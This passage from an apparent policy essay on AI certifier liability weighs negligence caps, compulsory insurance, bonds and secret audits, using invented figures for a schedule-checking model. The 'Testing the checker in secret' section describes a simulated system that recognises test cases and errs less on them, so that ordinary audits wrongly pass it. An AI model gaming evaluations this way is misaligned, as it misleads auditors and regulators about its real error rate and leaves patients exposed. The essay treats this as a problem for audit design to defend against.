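A more lenient rule would make certifiers liable only for gross negligence (extreme carelessness), as the EU does for credit rating agencies that break its rules. After the payments company Wirecard collapsed in an accounting scandal, Germany raised the caps on what auditors owe the companies that hire them and removed the caps for gross negligence. Langenbucher notes that the reform gave investors no new right to sue.

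The argument for such rules is that certifiers can buy insurance and will still take on difficult cases. Lord Steyn had the same concern about ship inspectors. But a checker that sold a cheap setting without much thought would usually pay nothing, even if spending a few cents more would have prevented the injury. They may also discourage vendors from measuring how often their checkers miss flaws. A vendor that measures a 40% miss rate and keeps selling looks worse in court than one that never measured, although both vendors' customers may be equally at risk.

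### Insurance and bonds

Holding B liable does not help the patient if B cannot pay. Compulsory insurance addresses this, and the AI Act already requires notified bodies to carry it. But insurance would do little to make B more careful if the insurer charged every vendor the same premium, and it would not help a tax client to whom B owes no duty.

A bond is money that B would deposit or have a bank guarantee, so that claimants could draw on it if B failed to pay. The right amount would be hard to choose. On the invented figures, B checks two million schedules a year for 200 clinics, and 40 of its approved errors cause injuries. A 20% share of those losses would be 7.2 million euros a year. A bond of one million would cover B's share of five of the 40 claims. A bond that covered all 40 might keep small companies out of the market, including some with better checkers than B's.

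### Testing the checker in secret

None of these rules works well if nobody knows how often B's model is wrong. The secret audits of live cases that deVadoss proposes could measure this. Before the first case arrives, the auditor publishes a locked record of which cases will be audited, which nobody can read or alter until the auditor opens it. The same sample can be used to score whoever certified the system.

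In one simulation, a system failed 6% of the time when the limit was 5%. If the system recognised every test case and made 60% fewer errors on those cases, an ordinary audit of 400 cases wrongly passed it 74% of the time. With a secret sample, the figure was 0.2%. Repeated attempts are also a risk. When simulated companies could retake the same test each time they reapplied, and the bad systems were exactly at the limit, 23% of the sequences of 24 applications included at least one wrong certificate. These simulations show how the method should work, not how often real companies would try to cheat it.

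Secret testing of B would need a large sample, because approved errors are rare. Of the 9,390 schedules that B's model approves at the clinic, 80 are wrong. An auditor who read 400 of them would find three or four errors on average, and two or three if the miss rate were 30% instead of 40%, so the audit could not distinguish the two rates. Combining samples from many clinics solves this. An auditor who read 1% of the approvals from all 200 clinics, about 18,800 schedules, would expect to find about 160 errors at a 40% miss rate and 120 at 30%.

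At 5 euros per reading, that would cost about 94,000 euros a year, or 5 cents for every schedule B checks. This could double the price of a check that costs a few cents, but 5 cents is small compared with the average harm of 18 euros per schedule. deVadoss warns that a company that controls how the sampled cases are judged can corrupt the result, so B should neither choose the auditor nor pay them directly. A levy on every check, paid into a common pool as in Gujarat, would avoid both problems.

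Such results would also make a presumption of fault fairer. B could defend itself with figures from cases it had not chosen, and a patient's lawyer would no longer have to rely on tests B had designed.
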